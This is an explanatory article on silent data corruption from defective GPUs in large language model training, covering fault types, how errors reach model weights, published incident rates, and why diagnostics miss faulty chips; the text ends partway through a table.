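# Silent data corruption in AI training: how undetected hardware faults can affect what a model learns

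## What is silent data corruption, and where in a training run can it occur?

Silent data corruption (SDC) occurs when computer hardware returns a wrong result without signaling an error, and the program continues with that result. Such errors matter in artificial intelligence because training a large language model uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. Much of the arithmetic they perform affects the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model does.

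ByteDance, the Chinese company that developed TikTok, ran into one of these errors while training a single model on about 10,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI training). *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) plots about forty steps of the run. The loss, a measure of the model's prediction error, spiked, and so did the gradient norm, the overall size of the change that the training program computed for the weights. The fault was in one GPU, which engineers removed before resuming the run.

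In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), Google's engineers define silent data corruption as a case where a program finishes normally but its output differs from that of an error-free run. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on ByteDance's clusters, separates silent corruption from two kinds of failure that engineers notice at once. In a crash, the program ends abnormally, for instance because it tried to use memory outside its bounds. In a detected unrecoverable error, hardware or software catches the fault, cannot repair it, and stops the program before the damage spreads.

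*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021), an early account of the problem from Meta, then called Facebook, describes a processor core that repeatedly computed 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0, although it computed 1.1 to the power of 52 correctly. The correct answer is about 156. A decompression program used the same power function to calculate file sizes, got 0 for files that had contents, and never wrote them out. Files went missing from a database while the machine's logs showed no errors.

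"Silent" means that the hardware reports no error, though the program may still fail visibly later. In one of the ByteDance cases that Zheng and colleagues describe, a GPU computed a remainder incorrectly. A few lines later, the program used the result to look up an entry past the end of a table and crashed. The error message led engineers to look for a bug in the code at the crash site, which was correct. Software bugs can produce the same symptoms as a bad chip. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the sources of SDC, and Lei and colleagues caught one with a system they had built to find faulty GPUs. Most of this literature nonetheless defines SDC as corruption caused by hardware.

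### Kinds of fault and their causes

A transient fault is a temporary error in a chip that has no defect. For example, a particle from cosmic radiation strikes the silicon and flips a bit or disturbs a signal, but the next calculation comes out right. Mitra and colleagues recall that in the early 2010s, engineers worried mainly about radiation, unsteady supply voltage and ageing circuits, and did not consider manufacturing defects a significant cause of errors. Data from large computing fleets have changed that view. Google found that known defects in chips cause wrong outputs far more often than radiation does, and ByteDance could reproduce every incident its detection system caught by using the same GPU. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) rate transient faults as a comparatively rare source of SDC on the ground,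 though proposals to put data centres in space could make them more important.

Most silent data corruption therefore comes from lasting defects. Manufacturers test each chip by running set patterns through it at chosen voltages, frequencies and temperatures, but some defective chips, called test escapes, pass. Some of these produce errors from the start. Others have a weak spot that fails only after weeks or months of use, which engineers call an early-life failure. Chips also age as current and heat wear down their circuits, for example through electromigration, in which current slowly carries metal atoms out of a wire.

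Researchers disagree about how much ageing contributes to these faults. Mitra and colleagues do not expect end-of-life ageing to explain early-life failures, because the chips usually fail well before the end of their expected lifetime. Zheng and colleagues attribute the faults they studied to cumulative wear. About 40% of the defective GPUs they tracked first gave errors around a year after deployment, and the vendor's analysis pointed to electrical stress that gradually alters resistance in the computing circuits. This timing alone does not establish wear as the cause, because a flaw that was present from manufacture and worsened under load would also take months to show.

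Defects also differ in how they affect a circuit. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) describes stuck-at faults, which fix one point in the circuit at 0 or 1 regardless of the input, and timing faults, which delay a signal. A signal must settle before the chip's next clock tick. If a degraded transistor or wire delays it too long, the circuit stores a wrong value. The delay may matter only at certain voltages or clock frequencies, so a chip that computes correctly can produce errors later in the day under a heavier load. Meta (2025) lists workload, temperature range, frequency and manufacturing parameters as contributors to these intermittent faults.

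A permanent fault is a defect that is always present, and an intermittent fault is one that shows only under some conditions. The two are hard to distinguish in practice because even a permanent fault produces errors only on some data. For example, a wire stuck at 0 causes no error when the calculation calls for a 0 at that point. For this reason, Tyagi and colleagues treat intermittent faults as permanent defects that corrupt only a fraction of operations, and Lei and colleagues use "permanent" for any fault that recurs on the same device.

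### What error-correcting codes protect

Error-correcting codes (ECC) have long protected memory chips against flipped bits by storing a few extra bits with each block of data. The simplest such bit is a parity bit, set so that the number of 1s in the block is even; if one bit flips, the count becomes odd. Several parity bits that cover overlapping parts of the block also reveal which bit flipped, so the hardware can flip it back. According to Altenbernd and colleagues, the most common codes can correct one flipped bit and detect two, but can't correct both. Three or more can go undetected. NVIDIA, the largest maker of GPUs for AI, builds single-bit correction into its recent designs, along with measures that keep an uncorrectable memory error from affecting other programs. Such an error is damaging, but it isn't silent because the hardware detects it.

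ECC protects a number once the hardware has stored it, but doesn't check whether the number was right to begin with. If a multiplier returns 5 for 2 × 3, the memory stores the 5 with matching check bits. Arithmetic units mostly lack an equivalent safeguard. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues found no correlation between ECC error counts and silent corruption on their defective GPUs. Transfers between machines are better protected because networks add their own parity checks or ECC. Lei and colleagues observed no corruption from communication, and think these layers of checking are a plausible reason.

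Stored data can also be corrupted. On one ByteDance machine, a single bit of a number in a GPU's main memory changed between the time the program wrote the number and the time it read it back. ECC is meant to repair this kind of error, but it did not react. Lei and colleagues suspect that the ECC protection itself had failed.

### How a chip stores a number

The damage from a wrong result depends partly on the number format. Much of today's training uses bfloat16, a 16-bit format with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 7 fraction bits. It works like scientific notation in base 2. Let s be the sign bit, E the exponent bits read as a whole number from 0 to 255, and F the fraction bits read as a whole number from 0 to 127. An ordinary number then has the value

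(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F/128).

For 1.5, s is 0, E is 127 and F is 64. Eight exponent bits give the format a wide range, roughly 10^−38 to 10^38, the same as the standard 32-bit format. It has only seven fraction bits, so its precision is low, and neighbouring values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. The format reserves E = 255 for infinity and for NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined operation such as 0 divided by 0. Flipping a fraction bit changes a number slightly, while flipping an exponent bit multiplies or divides it by a power of two that may be enormous.

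Hardware faults often do more than flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports the results of injecting faults into the circuit design of a production-class GPU over more than three million simulator hours. The wrong results included NaNs, infinities and values wiped to zero. When a fault did flip bits, it usually flipped more than one.

### One training step, from data to checkpoint

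A language model trains by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Before the first step, the training program sets the weights to random numbers and shuffles the text. A seed, a number chosen in advance, determines these random choices, so two runs with the same seed make the same ones. If the software also performs every operation in the same order, two machines without faults will produce identical weights. Researchers use this to isolate the effect of a fault. Altenbernd and colleagues compared pairs of training runs with the same seed, one with injected faults and one without, so they could attribute any difference between the weights to the faults.

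Large runs rely on data parallelism, in which many copies of the model each compute gradients on different text, then average them so that all copies change in the same way. Each process in the job is called a rank and usually has its own chip. When a model is too big for one chip, each copy spans a group of chips.

The step begins with the forward pass, in which each rank sends its text through the layers of the model. Most of the work is matrix multiplication. In simplified form, a layer with input X and weights W computes Y = XW, and the next layer takes Y as its input. These intermediate results are called activations. A fault at this stage corrupts some activations, and every later layer then works from them. The program discards activations at the end of the step, but a corrupted one can have a lasting effect because the program holds many activations in memory for use later in the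 same step. The memory fault at ByteDance occurred while activations were being held for this later use.

At the end of the forward pass, the program computes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, averaged over all tokens. In experiments by Tyagi and colleagues, a small GPT-2-type model with 124 million weights reached a loss of 3.352 without faults. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 28.5, meaning the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 or 29 equally likely tokens. A fault that corrupts only the final average shows engineers the wrong loss but doesn't affect the weights, unless the software skips the step in response. A fault in the probabilities is more serious because the gradient depends on them.

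The backward pass computes that gradient. It goes through the layers in reverse and performs two matrix multiplications for each one in the forward pass. If dY is the gradient that reaches a layer from the one after it, the layer computes

dW = XᵀdY and dX = dYWᵀ,

where the raised T means that the matrix has its rows and columns swapped. The program passes dX back to the previous layer and then discards it, but an error in dX will by then have entered the gradients of all earlier layers. An error in dW stays within one layer, yet the program keeps dW and uses it to change the weights. The formula for dW also contains X, which is how a wrong activation from the forward pass finds its way into the weights after all. Since two of every three multiplications belong to the backward pass, Tyagi and colleagues assume in their simulations that a defective chip corrupts it twice as often as the forward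 pass.

Next, the ranks average their gradients. With N copies of the model, an error of size e in one copy's gradient becomes an error of e/N in the average, but a single infinity or NaN makes the average infinite or undefined. Every copy then receives the same result, including any remaining error, so comparing the copies will not reveal it. The averaging can also introduce errors that network checks miss, because those checks cover the transfer of the numbers but not their addition.

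The optimizer turns the averaged gradient into new weights. AdamW, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

The optimizer then changes the weight in proportion to m/√v, apart from some small corrections. Altenbernd and colleagues used the common settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. At those settings, about 35% of a bad gradient's contribution to m remains after ten steps, and about 37% of its contribution to v remains after a thousand. The error therefore persists in both the weights and the optimizer's running averages, m and v, and the averages continue to affect updates long after the fault has passed. A fault in the optimizer's own arithmetic goes directly into the weights, with no averaging to dilute it. If every rank updates its own full copy of the model, though, such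 a fault at least makes one copy differ from the rest.

The training program periodically saves a checkpoint, which contains the weights, the optimizer's running averages and the run's place in the data, so that the run can resume after a failure. A checkpoint saved after a silent error contains the error, so replacing the faulty chip and restarting from that checkpoint brings the damage back. Engineers need a checkpoint from before the corruption began, but they may not be able to tell when that was, as they can with a crash. Zheng and colleagues warn that a job can keep producing invalid checkpoints for as long as it runs. A fault during saving would instead damage the checkpoint while leaving the running model sound, and the damage would be discovered only if someone had to load that checkpoint.

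## How often does it happen in large training runs?

Before anyone counted silent errors in AI training, three companies estimated what fraction of the ordinary processors (CPUs) in their data centres were defective. Those estimates are still a useful check on later counts from training runs.

### Defective processors in large fleets

In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) described how Google's engineers investigated crashes and damaged data that software bugs could not explain. The engineers noticed that the same few machines were repeatedly involved. They then ran test programs across the fleet and found a few bad cores (the separate processing units inside a CPU) for every several thousand machines. About half of the cores they had suspected proved faulty on closer investigation. The others were either sound or had errors that engineers could not reproduce.

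At Meta, Dixit and colleagues tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of defective CPUs, very roughly one for every thousand machines. The largest sample came from Alibaba, the Chinese retail and cloud company. *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on more than a million processors there, both before deployment and at intervals afterwards. About one in 2,800 (3.61 per 10,000) had defects that caused silent errors.

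The rates are hard to compare exactly because Google and Meta counted per machine, while Alibaba counted per processor, and a machine often holds two processors. Still, all three rates are at or somewhat below one per thousand. ZenML's *LLMOps database*, summarizing Meta's later work on AI hardware, gives a similar figure of about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for errors from cosmic rays. Each estimate depends on the tests used, since a core will pass as healthy if it fails only on a calculation the tests don't include.

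Defective chips vary widely in how often they produce errors. Zheng and colleagues repeatedly ran the training work that had exposed each of their defective GPUs. Some gave a wrong result every time, and others did so about once in a hundred million attempts. A fleet with one defective chip per thousand could therefore have errors constantly or hardly ever, and the only way to find out is to count errors during actual training.

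### Counts from training runs

Meta published an unusually detailed log from training Llama 3, a language model with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days, 419 of them unexpected. Meta attributed six of these to silent data corruption. The run used about 21.2 million GPU-hours (16,384 × 54 × 24), so it had on average one such interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours, or one every nine days.

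Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, chips it designs itself. According to Ma and colleagues, Google estimated in its report on the first Gemini models that silent corruption would occur every week or two during training. This figure is an estimate, though later papers sometimes repeat it as an observed frequency. Google did not publish the number of chips, so outsiders cannot convert the figure into a rate per chip-hour.

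*Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements from a later generation. Google's training software now immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares intermediate results chip by chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and about 6% of those repeats involved genuine hardware corruption. Multiplying the two shares gives roughly one confirmed corruption per 6,700 steps, or 15 per 100,000. The models trained on several groups of 8,960 TPUs each, but a rate per chip-hour can't be calculated here either without the exact number of groups and the length of a step.

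Alongside Meta's and Google's figures, Zheng and colleagues list a much larger one that needs careful interpretation: 6,096 "implicit errors" at ByteDance over three months. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports these incidents from 778,135 training jobs of all sizes. It calls a failure implicit when no error message or exit code points to its source. Of the 6,096 incidents, 5,506 were jobs that hung, 442 were drops in speed, and 148 were NaN values.

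Of these, only the NaNs are a typical symptom of silent corruption, and faulty code or bad data can cause them too. In one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues recorded four NaN incidents and traced three to the infrastructure and one to the user's code. Even the count of 148 would be an inaccurate measure of silent corruption, because it includes some NaNs caused by software bugs and omits every wrong result that never became a NaN.

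Meta's next log covers a job on about 32,000 GPUs, about twice the size of Llama 3's. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) classified 678 unexpected interruptions in this job and attributed 37 (5.5%) to numerical errors or silent data corruption. This category again includes NaNs, but engineers traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers, which points strongly to hardware. The job had 2.3 interruptions of all kinds per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, as was usual for that generation, there was one interruption of any kind per 83,000 GPU-hours and one from this category per 1.5 million GPU-hours.

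Seven bad servers among about 4,000 is a rate of 1.7 per thousand, in the same range as the rates in the CPU studies. If each server had a single bad GPU, the rate would be about 0.2 per thousand GPUs. The seven servers caused more than five interruptions each on average, and some investigations took days. The number of interruptions therefore depends on how quickly engineers find the bad servers as well as on how many there are.

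The count based on the most systematic search comes from Lei and colleagues, who built a detector called AEGIS into ByteDance's training software. Over 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS confirmed 18 incidents on 13 GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. If the same 10,000 GPUs had supplied all the hours, over about five months, the 13 faulty ones would be 1.3 per thousand.

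Of the 23 defective ByteDance GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, 10 failed a stress test outside training and 13 were found when they disrupted live jobs. The team's diagnosis system has handled 40 incidents. These figures can't be added to those of Lei and colleagues, because the two groups may have counted some of the same chips. Zheng and colleagues also don't give total GPU-hours, so their figures can't be converted into a rate.

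### Comparing the rates

The table shows the counts that can be converted to a common scale, with all failures in the Llama 3 run included for comparison. The last column gives the average time between events on 10,000 GPUs.

| Source | Events | Number | GPU-hours per event | Interval on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions attributed to silent corruption | 6 | 3.5 million | 15 days |
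| Salpekar and colleagues | Interruptions from numerical errors or silent corruption | 37 | 1.5 million | 6 days |
| Lei and colleagues | Incidents confirmed by a detector | 18 | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| Lei and colleagues | The same, counting only visible failures | 3 | 11.7 million | 49 days |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Unexpected interruptions of every kind | 419 | 51,000 | 5 hours |

The first three rates are within a factor of about two and a half of one another, but they measure different things. Meta counted the times a job stopped and engineers later traced the cause to silent data corruption. AEGIS checked for wrong results directly, whether or not the job stopped. Only three of the 18 incidents it found caused a failure that engineers would have noticed without it, such as a NaN in the loss.

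If ByteDance had counted only those three, its rate would have been less than a third of Llama 3's. ByteDance runs strict stress tests on every GPU before adding it to a training cluster, which may explain part of the gap. The companies may also have used different chips.

Chance could also explain much of the difference between the Llama 3 and ByteDance rates. If incidents occurred independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the six in Llama 3 would run from one per 1.6 million GPU-hours to one per 9.6 million. For the 18 at ByteDance, it would run from one per 1.2 million to one per 3.3 million. The true uncertainty is wider, because one bad chip can produce several incidents.

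The rate also changes over time within a single fleet. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second. If both halves contained the same number of GPU-hours, the rate fell from one incident per 1.3 million GPU-hours to one per 3.5 million. Lei and colleagues attribute the fall to the removal of faulty GPUs, which is plausible, though the numbers are small. Removing faulty GPUs would not bring the rate to zero, because some GPUs start to fail only after months of use.

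### Why the true rate is probably higher

A log of interruptions includes a silent error only if the error disrupts the job enough for someone to stop it and engineers then correctly identify the cause. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers often spend days or weeks on the training code and consider a hardware fault only after they have ruled out everything else. If a restart happens to work and they end the investigation early, the log will not list the error as silent corruption.

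Most errors may never prompt an investigation. In the faults simulated for *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, only 1.01% of the wrong values were NaNs or infinities, which training software commonly checks for. The share of incidents noticed could be higher, because one fault can corrupt thousands of values and a single NaN among them is enough to raise an alarm. Later calculations can also turn a very large wrong number into an infinity. Three of ByteDance's 18 incidents (17%) were visible, which is better evidence, although three is a very small number to rely on. If the same proportion held for Llama 3, its six interruptions would represent about 36 incidents, or one per 600,000 GPU-hours.

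AEGIS could also miss errors. To limit the slowdown to 0.86%, it checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications and skipped some lighter operations entirely. Lei and colleagues looked for missed errors by examining unexplained job failures and periodically running whole training tasks twice. They found one more faulty GPU, whose errors occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS did not monitor. The repeated runs otherwise gave matching losses, so the team believes it caught most incidents but cannot rule out others.

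Deciding what to count is difficult. For example, one GPU repeatedly produced suspicious numbers over a month, and AEGIS issued six warnings about it, but none of ByteDance's offline tests could reproduce a fault.

A single incident may also involve many wrong calculations, because a bad chip can corrupt many steps before a detector or an engineer catches it. The published counts measure how often engineers discover a problem, which is useful for planning repairs, but the number of wrong values that reached the weights could be far larger.

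### Ordinary failures and spare chips

Failures that stop the job at once are far more common. Meta attributed about one in 70 of the unexpected interruptions in the Llama 3 run to silent corruption. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs, 72 from the GPUs' main memory and 35 from network switches and cables.

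Both ByteDance papers that discuss this log give the interval between hardware failures as 2.78 hours, but that figure is 54 days divided by all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes about 78% of the 419 unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, or about one every four hours. Meta has since put the hardware share for the same model family at over 66% in its 2025 account and over 70% in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026). The categories probably differ, since the 78% includes unplanned maintenance.

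Most large jobs are synchronous, meaning every GPU must finish a step before any can start the next, so one such failure halts them all. Vashishtha (2026), a release engineer, gives a rough calculation in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back*. Suppose a job fails every three hours and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. On average, a failure destroys 15 minutes of work, and finding the fault, replacing the machine and restarting take perhaps another 15. The job then loses half an hour in every three hours, or a sixth of its time. Meta did better with Llama 3, keeping more than 90% of its training time productive.

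Larger clusters make the problem worse. Hoffman and Smith of NVIDIA warn in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (2026) that with more than 10,000 GPUs, a failure rate of 0.01% means failures every day. At the rate seen in Llama 3 training, 10,000 GPUs would have nearly five unexpected interruptions a day.

For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate a failure every 18 minutes and a recovery time of up to 10 minutes, which would leave 44% of the time for training. That is one failure per 30,000 GPU-hours, nearly three times the rate per GPU in their 32,000-GPU job. To reduce the lost time, they divide the GPUs into groups that each hold a copy of the model, so that only the group with the failed machine has to restart. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the delay to three minutes and raised productive time to 80%.

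Meta's newest large cluster, Prometheus in Ohio, contains hundreds of thousands of GPUs. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports about one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours while Meta trained its Muse Wonder models there, and one per 54,000 after later fixes. The Llama 3 run had one unexpected interruption per 51,000 GPU-hours. Training at Meta was therefore interrupted about as often per GPU-hour in 2026 as in 2024, although each newer GPU does much more work in an hour and 72 of them now operate as one tightly linked unit.

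Meta keeps some of these GPUs idle to limit the damage, according to ServerNews' *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (2026), a Russian summary of an October report in The Register. In each unit of 72 GPUs, 64 work and eight (11%) stand by as hot spares, ready to take over when another fails. Without spares, one failed GPU could halt training across the whole unit. The job still stops when a GPU fails, but the spares let it recover much faster.

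ServerNews also reports that Meta reduced interruptions from about 1,000 a day per 8,000 GPUs to about 11, with a target of two. The target matches Meta's stated aim of one interruption per 100,000 GPU-hours. But the current figure of 11 is higher than Meta's own figure of one interruption per 47,000 GPU-hours, which works out to about four a day per 8,000 GPUs. The two figures may cover different periods or sets of jobs.

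Spare GPUs help once someone knows which GPU to replace, but a chip that silently returns wrong results still appears to be working, so no one replaces it. At the rates that Meta and ByteDance have recorded, operators of a job on 100,000 GPUs would detect a case of silent corruption every 15 to 35 hours. These rates come from earlier training runs, and the rate for the GPUs in Prometheus may be higher or lower.

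## Why do defective chips pass their tests?

A GPU must pass the manufacturer's tests and then ByteDance's own stress tests before it joins a training job at the company, but some defective chips pass both. To understand why, Zheng and colleagues examined the 23 defective GPUs they had collected from ByteDance's clusters. Some of the faults appeared only after the chips entered service. Others affected only certain operations, number formats or input values, and some chips gave the right answer nearly every time, even on the work that had revealed their defects.

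### Faults that appear after testing

Only 25% of the faults appeared during burn-in, a period of heavy load before a chip enters service. Another 25% appeared within the first two months of service, 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. A test before deployment can't find a fault that hasn't developed yet. Zheng and colleagues contrast this timing with earlier work on CPUs, where engineers had seen faults mainly during early stress tests. Once a GPU began to give wrong results, its error rate usually rose.

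These dates show when engineers noticed each fault, and a chip that errs very rarely could have been defective for months before then. Engineers found some of the 23 GPUs through offline stress tests, so the timeline may partly reflect when ByteDance ran those tests. It also covers only about 350 days, so it can't show how many chips fail in their second or third year.

A fault can also disappear for a while. Lei and colleagues studied one GPU on which a diagnostic tool had reported a memory fault. After they rebooted the machine, the GPU passed every offline test. A month later it corrupted a training job again, and the tool reported the same fault.

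### Which calculations fail

Each operation on a GPU runs as a small program called a kernel. For each of the 23 GPUs, Zheng and colleagues recorded the kernel in which they first detected a wrong result. For four GPUs, it was ordinary matrix multiplication. For another four, it was a kernel for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. For three, it was FlashAttention, a widely used program for attention, the step in which a language model relates tokens to one another. Six other kernels, including one that computes averages, accounted for two GPUs each. Common stress tests multiply matrices over and over, but that operation produced the first detected error in only four of these GPUs.

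Whether a defective chip gives wrong results can also depend on the number format. Zheng and colleagues tested matrix multiplication in six formats on four of the GPUs. Three gave wrong results in the standard 32-bit format (FP32), and three in the 64-bit format (FP64). Two also failed in TF32, a shortened 32-bit format, and in 8-bit integers. All four gave correct results in the two 16-bit formats, bfloat16 and FP16. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits fail more often because they are larger and contain more transistors.

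Four chips are too few to establish that pattern, and other defective GPUs show the reverse. In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied faulty NVIDIA RTX cards from outside ByteDance. The cards made bfloat16 errors on their tensor cores, the units built for matrix multiplication, but passed checks in FP32, TF32 and 8-bit integers. Lei and colleagues traced a similar bfloat16 fault to a single execution unit, one of a GPU's many parallel computing blocks. The unit's matrix circuits gave wrong results, but its general-purpose circuits processed the same inputs correctly. A chip that passes a test in one format may therefore fail in another.

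Small test problems can miss a fault that larger ones reveal. On one class of faulty card, Yi and colleagues found errors in five of eight large matrix multiplications and in none of eight small ones. They ran another 288 small multiplications on the part of the chip that had failed, and every result was within the allowed rounding error.

Yi and colleagues designed a test with whole-number inputs to rule out rounding as the cause of an error. A GPU can store every intermediate sum in this test exactly, so the order of the additions makes no difference. The correct answer was 405,760, but a faulty card returned 405,613.25. The number of errors varied even when the work was the same, with 38, 24 and 54 wrong outputs in three runs of a comparison on the same kernel. When the team ran a suite of 69 arithmetic checks on a faulty card, only 15 detected a problem.

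The values in a calculation also affect whether a defective chip gets it wrong. Zheng and colleagues repeated matrix multiplications on three defective GPUs while varying the range of the inputs. In FP32, two of the chips made errors in every range, while the third made them only in certain ranges. The third chip's errors were also below 0.001, whereas one of the others had errors on the order of 10,000. Lei and colleagues saw a similar dependence when they multiplied the two input matrices by different scaling factors.

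Even a permanent defect causes errors only on some inputs, because different numbers put different signals on each wire. To cover every case, a test would have to try every operation with every combination of inputs, which is impossible for matrices with millions of entries.

### How often a test must be repeated

Even when a test uses the right operation, format and inputs, a defective chip may give the correct answer most of the time. Lei and colleagues trained nanoGPT, a small open-source language model, 50 times with identical settings on one GPU with a known fault. The loss diverged in only one run. If the true rate is one in 50, a single training run would miss the fault 98% of the time, and engineers would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

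Few operators test that much. The cloud provider Crusoe warns customers that passing NVIDIA's standard diagnostic doesn't rule out silent corruption. Its support page, *How-To Detect Silent Data Corruption in Distributed Training Jobs* by Kambli, recommends training a model two or three times on the suspect machine and comparing the loss curves. This comparison would expose a chip that makes frequent errors, but three runs would have only about a 6% chance of catching the nanoGPT fault.

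Lei and colleagues traced that fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated it 920,000 times. The correct result was about −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU sometimes returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The researchers estimate the overall error rate at two in a billion, but do not define what the rate counts.

The rate can't be errors per repetition, because three different wrong results require at least three errors, and three in 920,000 is about 3.3 in a million, some 1,600 times the stated rate. It may instead be errors per number in the output, since one matrix multiplication produces many numbers. In that case, if there were only three errors in total, the output would have had about 1,600 numbers, roughly a 40 × 40 matrix, which is small for language model training. A larger matrix would imply more errors. An output of 768 × 2,048 numbers, for example,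 would mean about 2,900 wrong values over the whole experiment. The rate could also be errors per individual multiplication inside the chip, so the unit remains unknown.

Zheng and colleagues report error rates from 100% down to 0.000001%, measured as the share of replays of the suspect work that produced a wrong tensor, or block of numbers. At the lowest rate, a test would need about 300 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing one error. That would take three and a half days on the suspect chip if each replay lasted a millisecond, and more than nine years if each lasted a second. The lowest figure must therefore come from very short pieces of work or from an extrapolation.

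Testing can take a long time even for more frequent errors. Wan and colleagues describe an error that depended on the data type and took more than eight hours of offline stress testing to trace to the faulty GPUs.

Testing can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results, the error rates of two defective GPUs fell, and NaNs appeared for the first time. They suspect the extra code altered the timing of operations inside the chip. Wan and colleagues report a case in which NVIDIA's diagnostic tool accidentally removed a limit on clock frequency settings, and the GPUs then ran more slowly than intended. A slower clock gives each signal more time to settle, so it could hide a timing fault that returns at normal speed.

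### Why temperature, clock and ECC readings look normal

Operators would not need such long tests if defective chips showed other signs of trouble. Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found nothing unusual in their temperatures, clock frequencies, hardware error reports, performance counters or status registers. ECC error counts did not help identify the defective GPUs either.

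These instruments monitor the chip's operating conditions and stored data but don't check its arithmetic. A wrong multiplication produces about as much heat as a correct one, and the clock can run regularly while a worn connection delivers one signal too late.

One GPU did behave visibly differently in a test, getting every FP64 matrix multiplication wrong and taking 50 times as long as normal. But language model training uses little FP64 arithmetic, so a training job on that GPU could have run at close to normal speed.

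### What simulated defects look like

Engineers can see a real chip's wrong answers, but usually not which circuit caused them. In a simulation, they can place a known defect in a known circuit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, by researchers from NVIDIA and two universities, simulates a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates. To keep the work manageable, the researchers reduced the GPU to two of its streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that do most of its computation.

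In each simulation, the researchers fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, ran one of 63 small test programs, and compared the contents of memory with those from a fault-free run. The programs performed additions, multiplications and matrix multiplications in several number formats. About 25,000 simulations ended in silent corruption. In another 28,000, the hardware detected an error or the program never finished.

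Before the simulations, the researchers removed the fault locations that a program's inputs could not reach. For one typical program, this left 1,507 of 6,925 locations. A defect at any of the other 78% could not have affected that program's results, so a chip with one such defect would have passed if the program had been used as a test.

The simulated faults often affected many numbers at once. About half of all wrong values (50.68%) were zeros, mostly because of faults in the control circuits that assign work to the rest of the chip. Such a fault can prevent a calculation from running, which leaves the memory unchanged, and the researchers had filled the memory with zeros beforehand. In a real training job, the same fault might leave old numbers from an earlier calculation. Zeros were also common because a single control fault often corrupted 20% to 75% of a multiprocessor's output.

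Among the numbers that the simulated faults corrupted without producing a zero, an infinity or a NaN, fewer than 40% had only one flipped bit. Studies of CPUs had reported single-bit flips in 72% to 98% of cases. The simulated faults also changed fraction bits more often than exponent bits, which the researchers attribute to the simpler circuits that handle exponents.

The errors also formed regular patterns in memory, for example at every fourth, eighth or sixteenth position. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 that share circuits, so one defect can affect the same positions in every group. The bfloat16 fault that Lei and colleagues traced to one execution unit similarly caused errors at regular intervals across the rows and columns of the output, mostly in runs of four.

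These results cast doubt on the common practice of studying silent corruption by flipping one randomly chosen bit in one number. Half of the bits in a bfloat16 number are exponent bits, so a random flip changes the exponent half of the time and often produces an extreme value. In the simulations, exponents were the part least often affected, and many numbers went wrong together. Random single-bit flips therefore probably produce errors that are too extreme and affect too few numbers. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* recommends that experiments draw their errors from the simulated patterns instead.

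The simulations behind those patterns included only points stuck at 0 or 1, whereas worn circuits often fail by delaying a signal. The researchers argue that most small defects would produce similar patterns because their effects travel through the same circuits. This is plausible, but they did not test it on defective GPUs.

### How many defective chips do diagnostics find?

ByteDance's engineers have published three different estimates of how well vendors' diagnostics work. According to Wan and colleagues, NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) finds 70% of the GPUs that cause silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues report that hardware tools, for which they cite EUD, find 30%. Lei and colleagues ran a vendor's diagnostics on eight machines with known faults, and the diagnostics identified two of the machines.

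Zheng and colleagues also tested two alternatives. GPU-Burn, an open-source stress test, keeps the chip busy with matrix multiplications. PEPPA-X searches for inputs that are especially likely to turn a fault into a wrong result.

| Source | Test | Share of defective GPUs found |
|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | NVIDIA's EUD | 70% (sample size not given) |
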